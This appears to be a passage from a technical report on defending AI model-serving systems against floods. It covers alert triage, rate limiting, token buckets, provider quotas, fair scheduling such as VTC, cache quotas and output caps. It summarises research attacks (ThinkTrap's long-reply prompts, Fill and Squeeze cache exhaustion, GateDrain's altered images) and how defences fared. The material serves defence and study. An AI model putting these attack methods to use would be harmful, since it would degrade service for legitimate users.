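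Reviewers need to check severity ratings even when the sender is honest. In *curl on OSS-Scanner*, Stenberg describes 45 supposed vulnerabilities that Anthropic's scanning service sent in one email on 5 November 2026. The service rated one as medium severity and the rest as low. The curl team accepted five as vulnerabilities, classed 36 as ordinary bugs and dismissed four. The team had also recently become stricter about what counts as a low-severity vulnerability, which saves time but could hide a flaw that later turns out to be serious.

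Random audits show whether the other rules are working. If the company reserves 5% of its review time for alerts chosen at random from the rest of the queue, its reviewers check about 54 of them a day. When junk fills the top of the ranking, they will find two or three real cases among those 54 and none among the 1,035 at the top. The audit catches few real cases, but it should show within a day or two that the ranking has failed. On a day when the ranking puts all the junk at the bottom, reviewers might miss about four real cases that they would have reached without the audit.

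The company can also make junk harder to send. Stenberg rejected the idea of charging people to report flaws in curl, because payments and refunds would create more work and a fee would put off some people with real findings. Proposed changes to curl's code, however, must pass about 200 automated checks before anyone spends time on them. For suspicious logins, the company could ask for a code from the user's phone before creating an alert. That would remove much of the junk, but reviewers would miss a thief who had also taken over the phone, so the company should still audit some logins that pass.

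A team can sometimes slow or stop incoming work, although a company can't pause its checks for stolen passwords. Stenberg entered the 45 scanner findings into curl's system over several days to spare the reviewers. Earlier, in July 2026, the project stopped accepting vulnerability reports for a month. The maintainers felt relieved within days and caught up on other work, though they expected a backlog and more duplicates afterwards. In October, *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (Stenberg, 2026) announced fixes, including one for curl's first high-severity flaw since 2023. There is no evidence that the pause delayed the flaw's discovery, but closing a reporting channel for a month could easily delay a report like that.

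The same choices arise when an attacker floods staff with requests to approve minor agent actions, which MITRE's *Spamming AI System with Chaff Data* also covers.

### Junk in the training data

Chaff can keep doing damage after the flood ends if the company retrains its detector on recent alerts. If the training software treats every alert as harmless unless a reviewer has marked it as malicious, the 58 real cases that nobody checked on each day of the attack would enter the training data labeled as harmless.

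The 2,000 junk logins cause problems when used to train a new model, even if reviewers correctly label them harmless. The detector flagged them because they resembled a password thief's logins, so a model trained not to flag them may also miss some real thieves. If tired reviewers label them malicious instead, the new model may flag more harmless logins and add to the workload.

TrackShield continually updates its estimate of what is normal. To avoid learning from an attack, it leaves out any frame that looks abnormal or triggers a limit. Gu and colleagues also started it with trusted video. They claim only that this limits contamination by obvious attacks, and they didn't test an attacker who changes the scene slowly enough to avoid setting off the alarm.

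A company that retrains its detector could follow the same principle by keeping unchecked alerts out of the training data and setting aside all data collected during a flood until someone has examined it. Some of that data is worth recovering because it may include the attack that the junk was meant to hide. Before deploying the new model, the company should test it on cases collected before the flood and keep the old model ready in case the new one performs worse.

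### When people stop trusting the detector

MITRE's *Erode AI Model Integrity* (AML.T0031) describes attackers who degrade a model's performance until its owners lose confidence in it. The owners may then waste money on repairs and go back to doing the model's work by hand. Chaff could have the same effect without changing the model. In the login example, the share of alerts that are real falls from one in 12 to one in 34, and a manager might wonder whether the detector is worth keeping.

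Switching off the overloaded detector would leave reviewers finding far fewer malicious logins. If they checked 1,089 logins chosen at random from the day's 102,000, they would expect to find one malicious login. When they choose at random from the logins the detector flags, they find 32. The company should keep using the detector until it has a replacement that finds more.

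## Setting rate limits and admitting requests

An operator that can't tell hostile requests from ordinary ones can still limit how much work it accepts. Admission control means deciding, before heavy computation begins, whether to accept, delay or refuse a request. Its most familiar form is the rate limit, a maximum amount of use per minute or per day. How well a rate limit works depends on what the operator counts and whether it knows who is sending the requests.

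### Five layers

The first layer of defence has to be outside the service. If a service has a 10-gigabit connection to the internet and attackers send it 100 gigabits a second, the connection fills up no matter how good the service's own filters are. The operator therefore routes its traffic through an internet provider or protection company with far larger connections, which discards the junk and passes on the rest. The service's machines should refuse traffic that arrives by any other route, or attackers who learn their address can bypass the protection. The protection should always be on, because most of the network floods that Cloudflare recorded ended within ten minutes, and a defence that someone has to switch on will often come too late.

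At the second layer, the network edge rejects malformed requests, oversized files and excessive connections from one address. The gateway then checks the sender's credentials, applies that customer's limit and finally caps the total work in progress.

The service runs the checks that use the fewest resources first because any work it does before refusing a request is wasted. It checks the customer's limit before the total limit so that one customer's surplus requests can't use up the shared allowance. Both limits are necessary because operators usually promise more than they could deliver to everyone at once. If 100 customers may each have four requests in progress, the server could face 400, but the 20 GiB cache in the earlier example has room for only 20 requests of 8,192 tokens.

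### The token bucket

Many services enforce these limits with a token bucket. Its "tokens" are permits and have nothing to do with text. Each customer has a bucket that holds a fixed maximum number of permits and refills at a steady rate. When a request arrives, the gateway first updates the bucket:

permits = min(capacity, permits left + refill rate × time since the last update)

If the bucket holds enough permits, the gateway removes one and accepts the request. Otherwise it refuses or delays the request. The gateway can take several permits for a request that uses more resources, as *Designing Scalable Rate Limiting Systems* (2026) explains.

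The table follows a bucket with a capacity of five permits and a refill rate of ten a minute, or one every six seconds.

| Time | Permits available | Requests arriving | Result | Permits left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 5 | 5 | All accepted | 0 |
| 3 s | 0.5 | 1 | Refused | 0.5 |
| 6 s | 1 | 1 | Accepted | 0 |
| 30 s | 4 | 1 | Accepted | 3 |
| 60 s | 5 (8 without the maximum) | 6 | 5 accepted, 1 refused | 0 |

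In any period, the customer can get at most as many requests as the bucket's capacity plus the refill rate multiplied by the length of the period. Here that is 15 in a minute, although the long-run rate is ten per minute. A counter that resets every minute is simpler but allows larger bursts, since a customer can send ten requests just before the reset and ten just after it.

If the bucket is small, a short burst of requests from an honest customer can fail even when the customer is well under the per-minute limit. Anthropic's *Rate limits* warns that the company may enforce a limit of 60 requests a minute as one request a second.

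### What to count

A limit of ten requests a minute permits 5,000 output tokens a minute if each reply has 500 tokens, but 327,680 if each has 32,768. The attacks in *ThinkTrap* stayed within ten requests a minute for this reason. Operators can also limit quantities other than requests, each of which protects a different resource.

| Unit | What it protects | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Requests per minute | Gateway and queue | Long prompts and long replies |
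| Input tokens per minute | Prefill | Short prompts that cause long replies |
| Output tokens per minute | Decode | Long prompts, and memory use |
| Simultaneous requests | Places in the batch | How much memory each request holds |
| Estimated compute | Accelerator time | Errors in the estimate |

Cunningham (2026), in *Token Management in Multi-Tenant AI Inference Platforms*, argues that limits on tokens per minute overlook the KV cache and the number of requests in progress. A formula in *Flow-Controlled Scheduling for LLM Inference with Provable Stability Guarantees* (2026) shows how much they can miss. A request with *l* input tokens and *o* output tokens holds *l* + 1 tokens in the cache at the first step and *l* + *o* at the last. Added up over all the steps, its memory use is:

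*l* × *o* + *o*(*o* + 1)/2

A request's memory use over time is the number of tokens it holds in the cache, summed over every step of generating the reply. A 2,000-token prompt with a 500-token reply uses about 1.1 million token-steps. A 500-token prompt with a 2,000-token reply uses 3 million, although both requests total 2,500 tokens. If the reply to the 2,000-token prompt is 32,768 tokens instead of 500, the request uses 602 million token-steps, which is 535 times as much for a reply 66 times as long. If the average per request, multiplied by the number of requests arriving per step, exceeds the cache's size in tokens, the server can't keep up.

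A limit on simultaneous requests is a simple way to contain long replies without guessing their length. In the *ThinkTrap* test, a limit of five would have kept the sender from running some 40 hostile replies at once. Someone whose replies take seven seconds could still send about 40 requests a minute under that limit.

An operator will usually want several of these limits together. The gateway in *Dispatch Control for Priority-Based, Multi-Tenant Workflows under Multi-Resource External Rate Limits* (2026) checks all the buckets in one step and takes permits only if every bucket has enough. If it took permits from one bucket at a time, a request could use up permits in the first bucket and then fail at the second.

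### Charging for a reply before it exists

When a request arrives, the gateway can count the tokens in the prompt, but the length of the reply isn't known yet. The gateway can reserve enough tokens for the longest reply the request allows, a setting usually called max_tokens, and refund the unused ones afterwards. Chen and colleagues use the same method for agents' budgets.

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, does this on Bedrock, its service for running models from several companies. AWS's *How tokens are counted in Amazon Bedrock* gives the example of a request with 4,000 new input tokens and a maximum reply of 32,000. Bedrock deducts 36,000 tokens from the customer's quota at the start. The actual reply is 1,000 tokens long, and Bedrock counts each output token five times for this model. The request therefore uses 9,000 tokens of quota, and Bedrock returns the other 27,000.

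Reserving too many tokens reduces the number of requests that can run at once. With a quota of 360,000 tokens a minute, only ten of these requests could start together, although the quota would cover the final charges for 40. If the customer doesn't set a maximum, AWS uses the model's own maximum, which may be 64,000 tokens.

The reservation can also be too small. If the maximum reply is 1,250 tokens, Bedrock reserves 5,250 for the same request, which still uses 9,000 tokens of quota. This happens because Bedrock counts each output token once in the reservation but five times in the final deduction. A customer could therefore start 68 such requests on a quota that covers 40. An operator building its own gateway should apply the same weights to the reservation and the final deduction.

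Anthropic ignores the maximum and counts output tokens as the model writes them. Customers can therefore set a high maximum without losing quota, but many long replies may already be in progress when the count reaches the limit. On a second Bedrock endpoint, generation stops partway through a reply if the output quota runs out, according to AWS's *Quotas for the bedrock-mantle endpoint*. This enforces the limit strictly but can leave the customer with an incomplete reply.

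### What the large providers limit

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and AWS publish their rate-limit rules, and none relies on request counts alone. The table gives the main limits on ordinary text requests in the second half of 2026.

| Provider | What it counts | Whose use it adds up | How it treats replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Requests, input tokens and output tokens per minute | The organisation's | Counts tokens as the model writes them |
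| OpenAI | Requests and tokens, per minute or per day | The organisation's and each project's | Includes the maximum reply length in its estimate |
| Google (Gemini) | Requests per minute and per day, input tokens per minute, spending per ten minutes | The project's | No general output-token limit, but a spending limit |
| AWS (Bedrock) | Tokens per minute and per day, and requests for some models | The account's | Reserves the maximum, then counts each output token up to 15 times |

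For Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's lowest standard limits are 4,000 requests, 500,000 input tokens and 100,000 output tokens a minute. A customer reaches the output limit after 200 requests if replies are 500 tokens long, and after about three if they are 32,768 tokens long, both far below the request limit.

Anthropic and OpenAI also limit how fast a customer's use can grow. OpenAI advises customers who have reached a million input tokens a minute to increase by no more than 50% every 15 minutes. At that pace, going from one million to four million takes about an hour. This slows both a sudden flood from one account and the growth of a customer with a successful product launch.

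Anthropic describes its limits as maximum use, not a guaranteed minimum, and Google gives a similar warning, so customers can't count on getting their full quota. Monthly spending caps can also interrupt service. An Anthropic customer on the lowest standard tier can spend $500 a month, after which service stops until the next month unless Anthropic approves a higher limit. An attacker who runs up that bill on the third of the month could cause an outage of almost four weeks.

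The provider's limit also can't protect a shop's visitors from each other, so the shop has to set its own limit per visitor. Similarly, the bank in the earlier example should divide its quota between the chatbot and the coding assistant. If the bank may use 40,000 input tokens a minute and restricts the coding assistant to 10,000, programmers can't take the remaining 30,000 from the chatbot. Anthropic lets customers do this by putting each use in its own workspace.

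### One attacker with many accounts

Per-account rate limits fail when an attacker can open enough accounts. If each account may send ten requests a minute, 100 accounts may send 1,000. *GateDrain* (Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues, 2026) measured how much damage this does and what it costs to prevent.

The GateDrain attack targets the image service described earlier, in which a device sends only the images it is unsure about to a cloud model. By altering images slightly, the attack raised the share sent to the cloud from 46% to 99.9%. In the test, clients submitted 50 images a second in total, and the cloud model could process about 36.5. Making half of the clients hostile took the cloud chip from 63% busy to fully busy and raised the 99th-percentile delay for legitimate cloud requests from 165 milliseconds to 1,738.

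Their defence, Bounded Escalation, doesn't try to recognise altered images. It limits what reaches the cloud in three ways:

- Each identity has a token bucket with five permits, which refills at 0.69 a second. That is one and a half times what an honest client needs.
- Clients who haven't logged in can join the queue only while fewer than 32 of its 64 places are full.
- Logged-in clients go first.

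The researchers also tested an optional global bucket shared by all anonymous clients. It holds 20 permits and refills at 14.95 permits a second. When the defence refuses an image, the device keeps its own answer.

In the main test, attackers sent 25 images a second to the cloud. When they used 25 identities, each exceeded its refill rate, and per-identity limits alone cut the delay for logged-in clients to 252 milliseconds. The attackers then spread the same traffic over 250 identities, and none exceeded its limit. The table shows the results of this second attack.

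| Defence | 99th-percentile delay, logged-in clients | 99th-percentile delay, all legitimate clients | Legitimate anonymous requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,738 ms | 1,738 ms | 0.8% |
| Limit per identity only | 1,730 ms | 1,729 ms | 1.8% |
| Priority for logged-in clients only | 77 ms | 5,262 ms | 0.8% |
| Bounded Escalation | 77 ms | 1,600 ms | 2.8% |
| Bounded Escalation with global bucket | 72 ms | 85 ms | 52.1% |

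The global bucket cut the delay for legitimate clients from 1,600 to 85 milliseconds but refused more than half of the legitimate anonymous requests. The survey by Gu and colleagues gives the starting delay, without any defence, as about 1.7 seconds. The refusal rate was high because honest anonymous clients sent about 6 images a second and attackers sent 25, while the bucket admitted only about 15 of the 31 and had no way to favour the honest ones.

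For an image classifier, a refusal does limited harm because the device already has an answer. Gu and colleagues estimate that overall accuracy fell from 89.7% to 85.5%. A chatbot may have no other answer to give when it refuses a question.

The operator can choose a different balance by changing the refill rate. At 32 permits a second, the defence refused only 3% of legitimate anonymous requests, but the delay rose again to about 1.5 seconds. At 8 a second, it refused 74%.

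With a suitable limit, a global bucket for anonymous clients worked nearly as well alone as with the rest of the defence. At 14.95 permits a second, the delay was 94 milliseconds with the bucket alone and 87 with the full defence in the same set of runs, and both refused the same share. When the limit was too loose, at 32 permits a second, logged-in clients waited 1,623 milliseconds with the bucket alone and 76 with the full defence. Giving known customers priority therefore helps protect them if the limit is set too high.

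These results come from a simulated queue for one chip that processes one image at a time, so the delays won't carry over to a language model with continuous batching. The researchers also assumed that attackers had no logged-in accounts. An attacker using a stolen account would get the same priority as its owner.

### Making extra accounts expensive

Operators can make it slower and more expensive for attackers to collect useful accounts. To reach the second paid tier for Gemini, a Google customer must pay $100 and wait three days after the first payment. The third tier requires $1,000 and 30 days. Anthropic may start new organisations below its standard limits, and AWS's *Quotas for Amazon Bedrock* lists payment history and fraudulent use among the reasons for changing a quota.

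An attacker would have to pay $10,000 in advance and wait at least three days to get 100 accounts on Google's second tier. That would deter many people, but attackers can avoid most of the cost by using stolen payment cards or access keys. Payment is also a weak barrier under flat subscriptions, so these still need usage limits. As Li and colleagues point out, many chatbots charge a fixed monthly fee, so longer replies cost the sender nothing extra.

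Proof of work requires the client's computer to solve a puzzle before the service processes its request. The puzzle takes a second or two to solve, but the service can check the answer almost instantly. This could help against a flood. If each puzzle takes two seconds, an attacker sending 1,000 requests a second needs about 2,000 processors working continuously. But an attacker sending ten computationally heavy prompts a minute would need one processor for only 20 seconds of every minute, so the puzzle would hardly hinder them. Making it much harder would mainly slow down people with old phones, while an attacker with a botnet uses other people's machines without paying for them.

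### Keeping room for known customers

An operator can instead reserve capacity for customers it knows. Cunningham proposes five classes of service. The top two have reserved capacity that the operator never takes back. The lower classes either give up part of their share when capacity is short or use only what is left over. When the servers are overloaded, the gateway refuses requests from the lower classes first.

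In a test on vLLM servers, admission control kept the 99th-percentile delay for guaranteed customers below 1.2 seconds, compared with more than 19 seconds without it. The gateway made admission decisions before requests reached the servers, so the serving software needed no changes.

Reserved capacity is expensive if it stands idle. Cunningham's design lets some other customers borrow spare capacity until it is needed, although a long reply already in progress may not free its memory immediately. An ordinary quota doesn't guarantee service, so a customer with a critical function may find a reservation worth paying for. OpenAI sells large customers more predictable capacity, and Google has a priority service whose limits are by default 30% of the standard ones.

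### Refusing early under overload

The total limit should come from a load test that measures goodput. The tests by Bhimani and colleagues showed that a limit set at maximum throughput could be far too high.

A service that has to refuse a request should do so before spending any accelerator time on it. *Mooncake* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes how this works at Kimi, a chatbot from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Kimi uses separate machines for prefill and decode. Under the original policy, the decode machines could be full by the time a request finished prefill, which wasted all the work on its prompt.

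The researchers replayed 23,000 real requests at twice the original speed on a test cluster. Checking both groups of machines before prefill began reduced refusals from 4,183 to 3,771. Prompts averaged about 8,000 tokens and replies about 200, so prefill was a large part of the work. A service with short prompts would probably gain less.

Early refusal also made the load swing. When the decode machines were quiet, the system admitted many requests, which later reached those machines together and filled them. The system then refused new requests, leaving the prefill machines idle until the cycle began again. Qin and colleagues reduced these swings by predicting how busy the decode machines would be when each request reached them. This cut refusals to 3,589, 14% fewer than under the original policy. They assumed that every reply takes the same time to generate, which would be less accurate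 if an attacker sent requests that produce unusually long replies.

*Service-Induced Congestion in Memory-Constrained LLM Serving*, a later paper, uses a simulation to study how quickly a server should admit requests that do fit in memory. When the server admitted every request it had room for, it had 2,232 evictions. Admitting at most five new requests per step eliminated the evictions, cut the average delay by 18.9% and raised throughput by 28.3%. The researchers chose five by trying every value from one to ten on that workload, so another server would need its own test.

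Admission control often accounts for only part of a system's improvement. *GoodServe* (2026) combines it with reply-length prediction and moving requests between servers. In one setting, removing admission control reduced goodput by 7.7%, while replacing the length predictor with a simpler one reduced it by 33.9%.

Customers of a model provider can also refuse or delay requests before sending them to the provider's model. *Scheduling the Unschedulable* (2026) compared a policy that does this based on how much computation each request is estimated to need with one that treats all requests alike. When computation-heavy requests dominated a heavy load, uniform treatment reduced the number of completed requests, while the estimate-based policy avoided that drop. The estimate-based policy was also more sensitive to errors in the estimates under those conditions. Such a policy is unfair to people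 with legitimate long documents, so jobs that nobody is waiting for should be stored rather than discarded. In *Cap-and-Track* (2026), refused jobs stay in storage until capacity returns.

### Refusals that affect other customers

Even when a gateway gives each customer a separate quota, one customer's refused requests can harm another. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Cooldown Landmines*, found this fault in LiteLLM, a gateway that distributes requests among several model servers. When a server appears to fail, LiteLLM briefly stops sending it requests (for five seconds by default). All customers share this record of failures.

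LiteLLM could also record a failure when it refused a customer for exceeding that customer's own limit. In one test, two refused requests diverted another customer from both of its main servers, although neither request had reached a server. If a diverted customer allows processing only in Europe and the gateway has excluded every European server, the gateway must either send the data outside Europe or refuse service.

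Gao and colleagues changed the gateway so that refusals under a customer's own limit no longer count as server failures, and rate-limit errors from the servers themselves are recorded separately for each customer. After the servers had recovered from a burst of traffic, the original version still diverted 54 of the second customer's 60 requests, while the version with separate records diverted none. But each customer now has to discover an overloaded server independently, which sends more requests to a server that is already full.

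## Isolating customers inside the serving system

Requests that the gateway accepts from different customers share the same chips, batch and KV cache. By default, vLLM admits them in order of arrival, so a customer who sends 1,000 requests in one second puts all of them ahead of everyone else's next request. The operator can still decide whose request runs next, how much memory each customer may use, how long a request may run and which customers share a machine.

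### Sharing by tokens

*Fairness in Serving Large Language Models* (OSDI 2024) introduced the Virtual Token Counter (VTC), which later schedulers use as a baseline. The server keeps a counter of the service each customer has received. When it has room for another request, it admits the oldest one from the waiting customer with the lowest counter. It adds the prompt's tokens to the counter at once and the output tokens as the model generates them, so it works without predicting the length of a reply. In the paper's tests, each output token counted twice as much as a prompt token.

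When a customer returns after having nothing in the queue, the server also raises their counter to the lowest counter among the customers already waiting, if it is below that.

Suppose two customers share a server that runs one request at a time. Customer A sends ten requests at once and keeps sending more. Each has a 100-token prompt and a 200-token reply, so it adds 500 to A's counter (100 + 2 × 200). Customer B's requests have 100-token prompts and 50-token replies, so each adds 200 to B's counter.

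| Event | A's counter | B's counter | Who runs next |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's ten requests arrive | 0 | 0 | A |
| B sends three requests when A's first reply is a quarter written | 200 | Raised from 0 to 200 | A continues |
| A's first request finishes | 500 | 200 | B |
| B's first request finishes | 500 | 400 | B |
| B's second request finishes | 500 | 600 | A |
| A's second request finishes | 1,000 | 600 | B |
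| B's third request finishes, and B goes quiet | 1,000 | 800 | A |
| B returns when A's fifth reply is half written | 2,300 | Raised from 800 to 2,300 | A continues |
| A's fifth request finishes | 2,500 | 2,300 | B |

With VTC, B's first request waits only for A's current request to finish, whereas serving requests in order of arrival would have made it wait for all ten of A's. If the server hadn't raised B's counter from 800, B could have run nine requests in a row on its return. An attacker could then have gained the same advantage by opening an account, leaving it idle and sending a burst.

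VTC doesn't leave capacity idle to keep things fair, so A can use the whole server when B isn't sending requests. A fixed limit on requests per minute would restrict A even then. In one test, a customer sent 30 requests a minute, less than half the server's capacity, while another gradually increased its traffic to well over half. The first customer's response time barely changed.

A real server runs many requests at once, so the shares are only approximately equal. If two customers always have requests waiting, the difference in the service they receive over any period is at most:

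2 × max(input weight × longest prompt, output weight × tokens the batch can hold)

For the 20 GiB cache in the earlier example, which holds 163,840 tokens, this limit comes to 655,360 weighted tokens, or ten replies of 32,768 tokens each. It stays the same however long the overload lasts. The paper also proves that a scheduler that always fills the available memory and never interrupts a running request cannot guarantee a difference smaller than half this limit.

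### What fair shares leave open

VTC protects a customer who asks for well under an equal share of the server. With ten active customers, an equal share is 10%. If an attacker opens 90 more accounts, that share falls to 1%. To limit this, an operator can keep one counter for each paying organisation and one for all unverified accounts combined, though honest newcomers then have to split one share with the attacker.

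Memory is harder to isolate. In the published algorithm, the server stops admitting requests if the chosen customer's request doesn't fit in the cache, even if another customer's would. It also can't take memory back from a request that is already running. Fair scheduling therefore changes whose request reaches the front of the queue, but a large request at the front can still block the others.

Counting tokens also understates the resources that long replies use. With a 2,000-token prompt, VTC counts a request with a 32,768-token reply as 22.5 times as much usage as one with a 500-token reply, although the longer request uses 535 times as much memory over time. *Justitia* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measures memory held over time instead. VTC can use a similar measure, because it was designed to allow other formulas for usage.

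Yang and colleagues designed their scheduler for agents that run several model calls at once. The scheduler works out the order in which agents would finish under equal sharing, then gives each agent in turn all the resources it can use. When two document-merging agents shared one chip, this cut their average completion time from 210 seconds to 166 without delaying either. In a larger test, average completion time was 57.5% lower than with VTC, and 8% of agents finished later, by less than 10% on average. The method has to predict each agent's resource use from earlier runs, which is risky when an attacker is trying to make a request unexpectedly long.

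Other successors address different weaknesses:

- *Locality-aware Fair Scheduling in LLM Serving* (2025) takes account of requests that begin with the same text, which a server can process more cheaply together. Its throughput was up to 2.87 times VTC's.
- *Equinox* (2025) keeps two counters per customer, one for fairness to users and one for the use of resources.
- *Efficiency and Cost Alignment in Batched LLM Serving via Resource-Fair Scheduling* (2026) deals with long requests that slow down short ones in the same batch. In its mathematical model, a request can join a batch only if a fairness condition still holds.

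Operators can already get simpler versions in serving software. llm-d's *Flow Control* describes an open-source gateway that keeps a separate queue for each customer and takes one request from each in turn. Red Hat (2026) made this feature generally available in a commercial product in August 2026. In Red Hat's benchmark, a customer who sent a large burst waited much longer than other customers at the same priority.

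Such turns are measured in requests rather than tokens, so a customer whose replies are 32,768 tokens long can get about 160 times as much output per turn as one whose replies are 200 tokens long. The operator also has to switch the feature on, because by default llm-d still handles requests roughly in the order they arrive. Red Hat's *Chapter 7. Managing mixed workloads with priority queuing* warns that under the default policy one customer can starve others that have the same priority.

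### Choosing which users to inconvenience

Every control inside the server protects some users at the expense of others.

| Control | Failure it prevents | Legitimate use it harms |
|---|---|---|
| Fair scheduling | One customer's burst delays everyone's next request | Large jobs during busy hours |
| Memory quota per customer | One customer fills the cache | Long documents, even when memory is free |
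| Letting small requests pass | A large request at the front blocks small ones | Large requests, which may wait indefinitely |
| Priority classes | Unimportant work delays critical work | Free users and overnight jobs |
| Output cap | A reply runs on for thousands of tokens | Long reasoning, programs and translations |
| Timeout | Stuck or abandoned requests hold memory | Replies that are slow because of the overload |
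| Separate hardware | Customers compete for the same chips and cache | Bursts that could have used another pool's idle chips |

A **memory quota** is the most direct protection against a full cache. If each customer can hold at most a quarter of the 163,840-token cache, or 40,960 tokens, an attacker with one account can run only one 32,768-token reply or ten 4,096-token replies at once. But a lawyer couldn't submit a 60,000-token contract even at night, when the cache is nearly empty. Four hostile accounts could still fill the cache, so the quota should apply to the paying organisation rather than to each account.

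Few systems have such quotas. *Separating Intelligence from Inference* (2026) specifies limits for the whole cache, each department and each user session, and notes that PagedAttention, the memory manager introduced with vLLM, enforces no quotas between customers. The survey *From Tensor Buffer to Distributed Memory Hierarchy* (2026) found no published system that formally defines how much cache a conversation may keep between turns. Cunningham assigns each customer a share of the cache, but for each request the gateway checks only tokens and the number of requests in progress, and customers who use too much cache are given lower priority.

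**Letting small requests pass** a blocked large one would keep short questions moving when the cache is nearly full. But small requests could keep taking memory as it becomes free, so the large one never starts. To prevent this, an operator could let others pass for 30 seconds and then hold the queue until the large request fits. Wang and colleagues warn that attackers could also send small requests to take up the freed memory. They suggest evicting the request that holds the most memory instead of the newest one, which would evict attackers' requests more often but also force honest users' long requests to start again.

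**Priority classes** can be strict or proportional. In llm-d, a lower class gets nothing while a higher one has requests ready to run. A weighted version of VTC gives a customer with twice the weight twice the service, so nobody's share falls to zero. Cunningham's gateway raises the priority of customers who have recently received less than their share. In a test that halved the server's capacity, it refused 317 of a batch job's requests because their priority was too low, but none of a coding assistant's. The batch job's priority rose as the shortage continued, which reduced the gap between their priorities from 4.6-fold to 3.9-fold.

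Priority in the queue doesn't free memory that other requests already hold. llm-d has an optional setting that ends running low-priority requests when higher-priority ones are stuck. A customer whose request is ended has to send it again, so the setting suits batch jobs better than an agent that might repeat a payment. The gateway must set the priority and customer labels itself. Otherwise an attacker can label each request "premium" or invent a new customer name.

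If llm-d's gateway component crashes, the project's recommended setup sends requests straight to the model servers without queueing or priorities. This keeps the service available in normal conditions but removes the protection, perhaps during an attack. The alternative setting refuses all requests until the component recovers. Operators should choose a setting in advance and test what happens when the component crashes.

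### Output caps and timeouts

Li and colleagues tested output caps on the four-card server that their attack had crashed. With a cap of 128 tokens, the server kept its normal speed under ten hostile requests a minute. With a cap of 256, it still slowed significantly, and a cap of 1,024 made almost no difference. They concluded that a cap low enough to stop the slowdown would make answers too short for users.

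That conclusion comes from a server with old cards and software not built for many users at once, so it may not apply to a modern one. Suppose the attack instead reached a server with continuous batching, the 20 GiB cache and 35 milliseconds between tokens. A 1,024-token reply would take 36 seconds, so about six hostile replies would be in progress at any time. They would hold at most 6,144 tokens plus their prompts, or about 4% of the cache. With a cap of 32,768 tokens per reply, each would take 19 minutes, and the attack would eventually need far more memory than the server has.

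Wang and colleagues found some evidence that short context limits help. They attacked Llama-3.1-8B with a maximum context of 8,192 tokens. The mean time to first token was 127 milliseconds under the Fill and Squeeze attack, compared with 144 without an attack, and the server evicted only 27 requests. But the gap between tokens still rose from 32 to 54 milliseconds. This model also tends to end its replies early, so it is unclear from this test how much of the protection came from the limit.

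An operator can set different caps on reply length for different uses. The bank's chatbot may need only 500 tokens to explain a card charge, while the coding assistant may need thousands to write a program. A single cap for both would either cut programs short or let the chatbot write very long replies.

Unlike a token cap, a timeout can cut off legitimate replies just because an attack has slowed the server. At 35 milliseconds a token, a 1,000-token reply takes 35 seconds. At the 194 milliseconds that Wang and colleagues measured under attack, it takes more than three minutes. A two-minute timeout would not affect this reply on a normal day, but during an attack it would cut the reply off after the server had generated most of it. A token cap is therefore a better way to limit length, and a generous timeout can catch stuck requests.

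A separate timeout for the queue keeps the server from working on requests whose senders have given up. One of llm-d's example configurations sets this timeout to 60 seconds. Any timeout on a running request must also stop the model from generating, because the request occupies the cache until generation stops. An operator can check this by cancelling a long request and watching whether memory use falls.

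### The defence experiment in *ThinkTrap*

Li and colleagues also tested two defences on a larger server with eight Huawei Ascend 910B processors, each with 64 GB of memory. The server ran a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and normally handled requests in order of arrival. As before, the attacker sent ten prompts a minute.

One defence checked each reply for recurring four-token sequences and stopped the reply if it found too many. The service still collapsed after several tens of hostile prompts, which takes a few minutes at ten prompts a minute. The detector missed many hostile replies because they repeated ideas more than exact words. Inspecting every reply also reduced throughput from the start.

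The other defence divided each request's work into fixed portions, for example 1,024 tokens. When a request had used its portion, the server paused it, saved its state and moved it behind the other waiting requests. This kept the service running against a single attacker. Li and colleagues report that it also significantly slowed long legitimate tasks. A 200-token answer finishes within one portion, but a 10,000-token mathematical proof needs ten and may queue again after each of the first nine.

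They argue that several attackers sending long requests together could still congest the queue, but they didn't measure this. Congestion seems likely, because each honest request would then wait behind part of every hostile one. The server also needs memory to store the state of paused requests.

The experiment is good evidence for limiting how long one request can run without a break. Li and colleagues say they followed VTC's policy, but the experiment doesn't test VTC, because VTC doesn't interrupt running requests or use fixed portions. They also write in one place that the server ended requests at the limit instead of pausing them. If so, some of the protection came from an output cap.

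### More chips and separate pools

Wang and colleagues tested whether extra hardware could absorb their attack. They spread one model over two, four and then eight L40S cards and kept the attack's strength fixed. The wait for the first token was much shorter with four cards than with two. With eight, ordinary users could take up the places in the batch, and the attack no longer had a serious effect.

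Adding cards in this way increases the cache more than proportionally, because the model's weights take up the same total space. If the weights need 16 GB and the server can use 90% of each 48 GB card, two cards leave about 70 GB for the cache and eight leave about 330 GB. But an attacker can also send more requests, which this test didn't allow, so the test shows only that eight cards were enough for one attack on one machine.

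Wang and colleagues report measurements for only two defences, the added cards and the model with short limits. They discuss memory quotas, letting small requests pass, fair scheduling and different eviction rules, but leave testing them to future work. They also suggest sending output in larger pieces, since their attack uses the timing of individual tokens to estimate how full the cache is. A version that couldn't adapt to the state of the cache raised the mean time to first token to 3.6 seconds, compared with 12.1 for the adaptive version. Hiding the timing might therefore weaken the attack but wouldn't stop it, and users would see replies arrive in bursts.

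Separate hardware pools give stronger isolation than any rule for sharing a cache. If the bank's chatbot has two cards of its own, an attack on another customer's cards can't fill the chatbot's cache. Hostile visitors to the chatbot itself still can, and it now has only 70 GB of cache instead of a share of 330 GB. The chatbot can also fail along with the other pools if they all depend on the same gateway.

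The main drawback of dedicated hardware is the cost of idle chips, which Cunningham and Red Hat both give as a reason to share. An operator could compromise by reserving a small pool for critical customers and sharing the rest.

### Spare capacity and autoscaling

Suppose a machine is 80% busy and an attack adds work equal to another 60% of its capacity. If a second identical machine is already running, each is 70% busy and no lasting backlog forms. If the operator needs five minutes to start the second machine, two minutes' worth of unfinished work builds up, and the two machines then take three minutes and 20 seconds to clear it. The real delay could be longer, because a full cache reduces the first machine's capacity.

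Part of the start-up time is unavoidable. A 70-billion-parameter model with 2 bytes per parameter has 140 GB of weights, which take two minutes and 20 seconds to load at 1 GB a second. The operator may also have to wait for the cloud company to provide a machine and for the software to start. There may be no machine to rent, particularly if the cloud company's other customers are also short of capacity. Start-up times vary so much that operators should measure their own, preferably at a busy hour.

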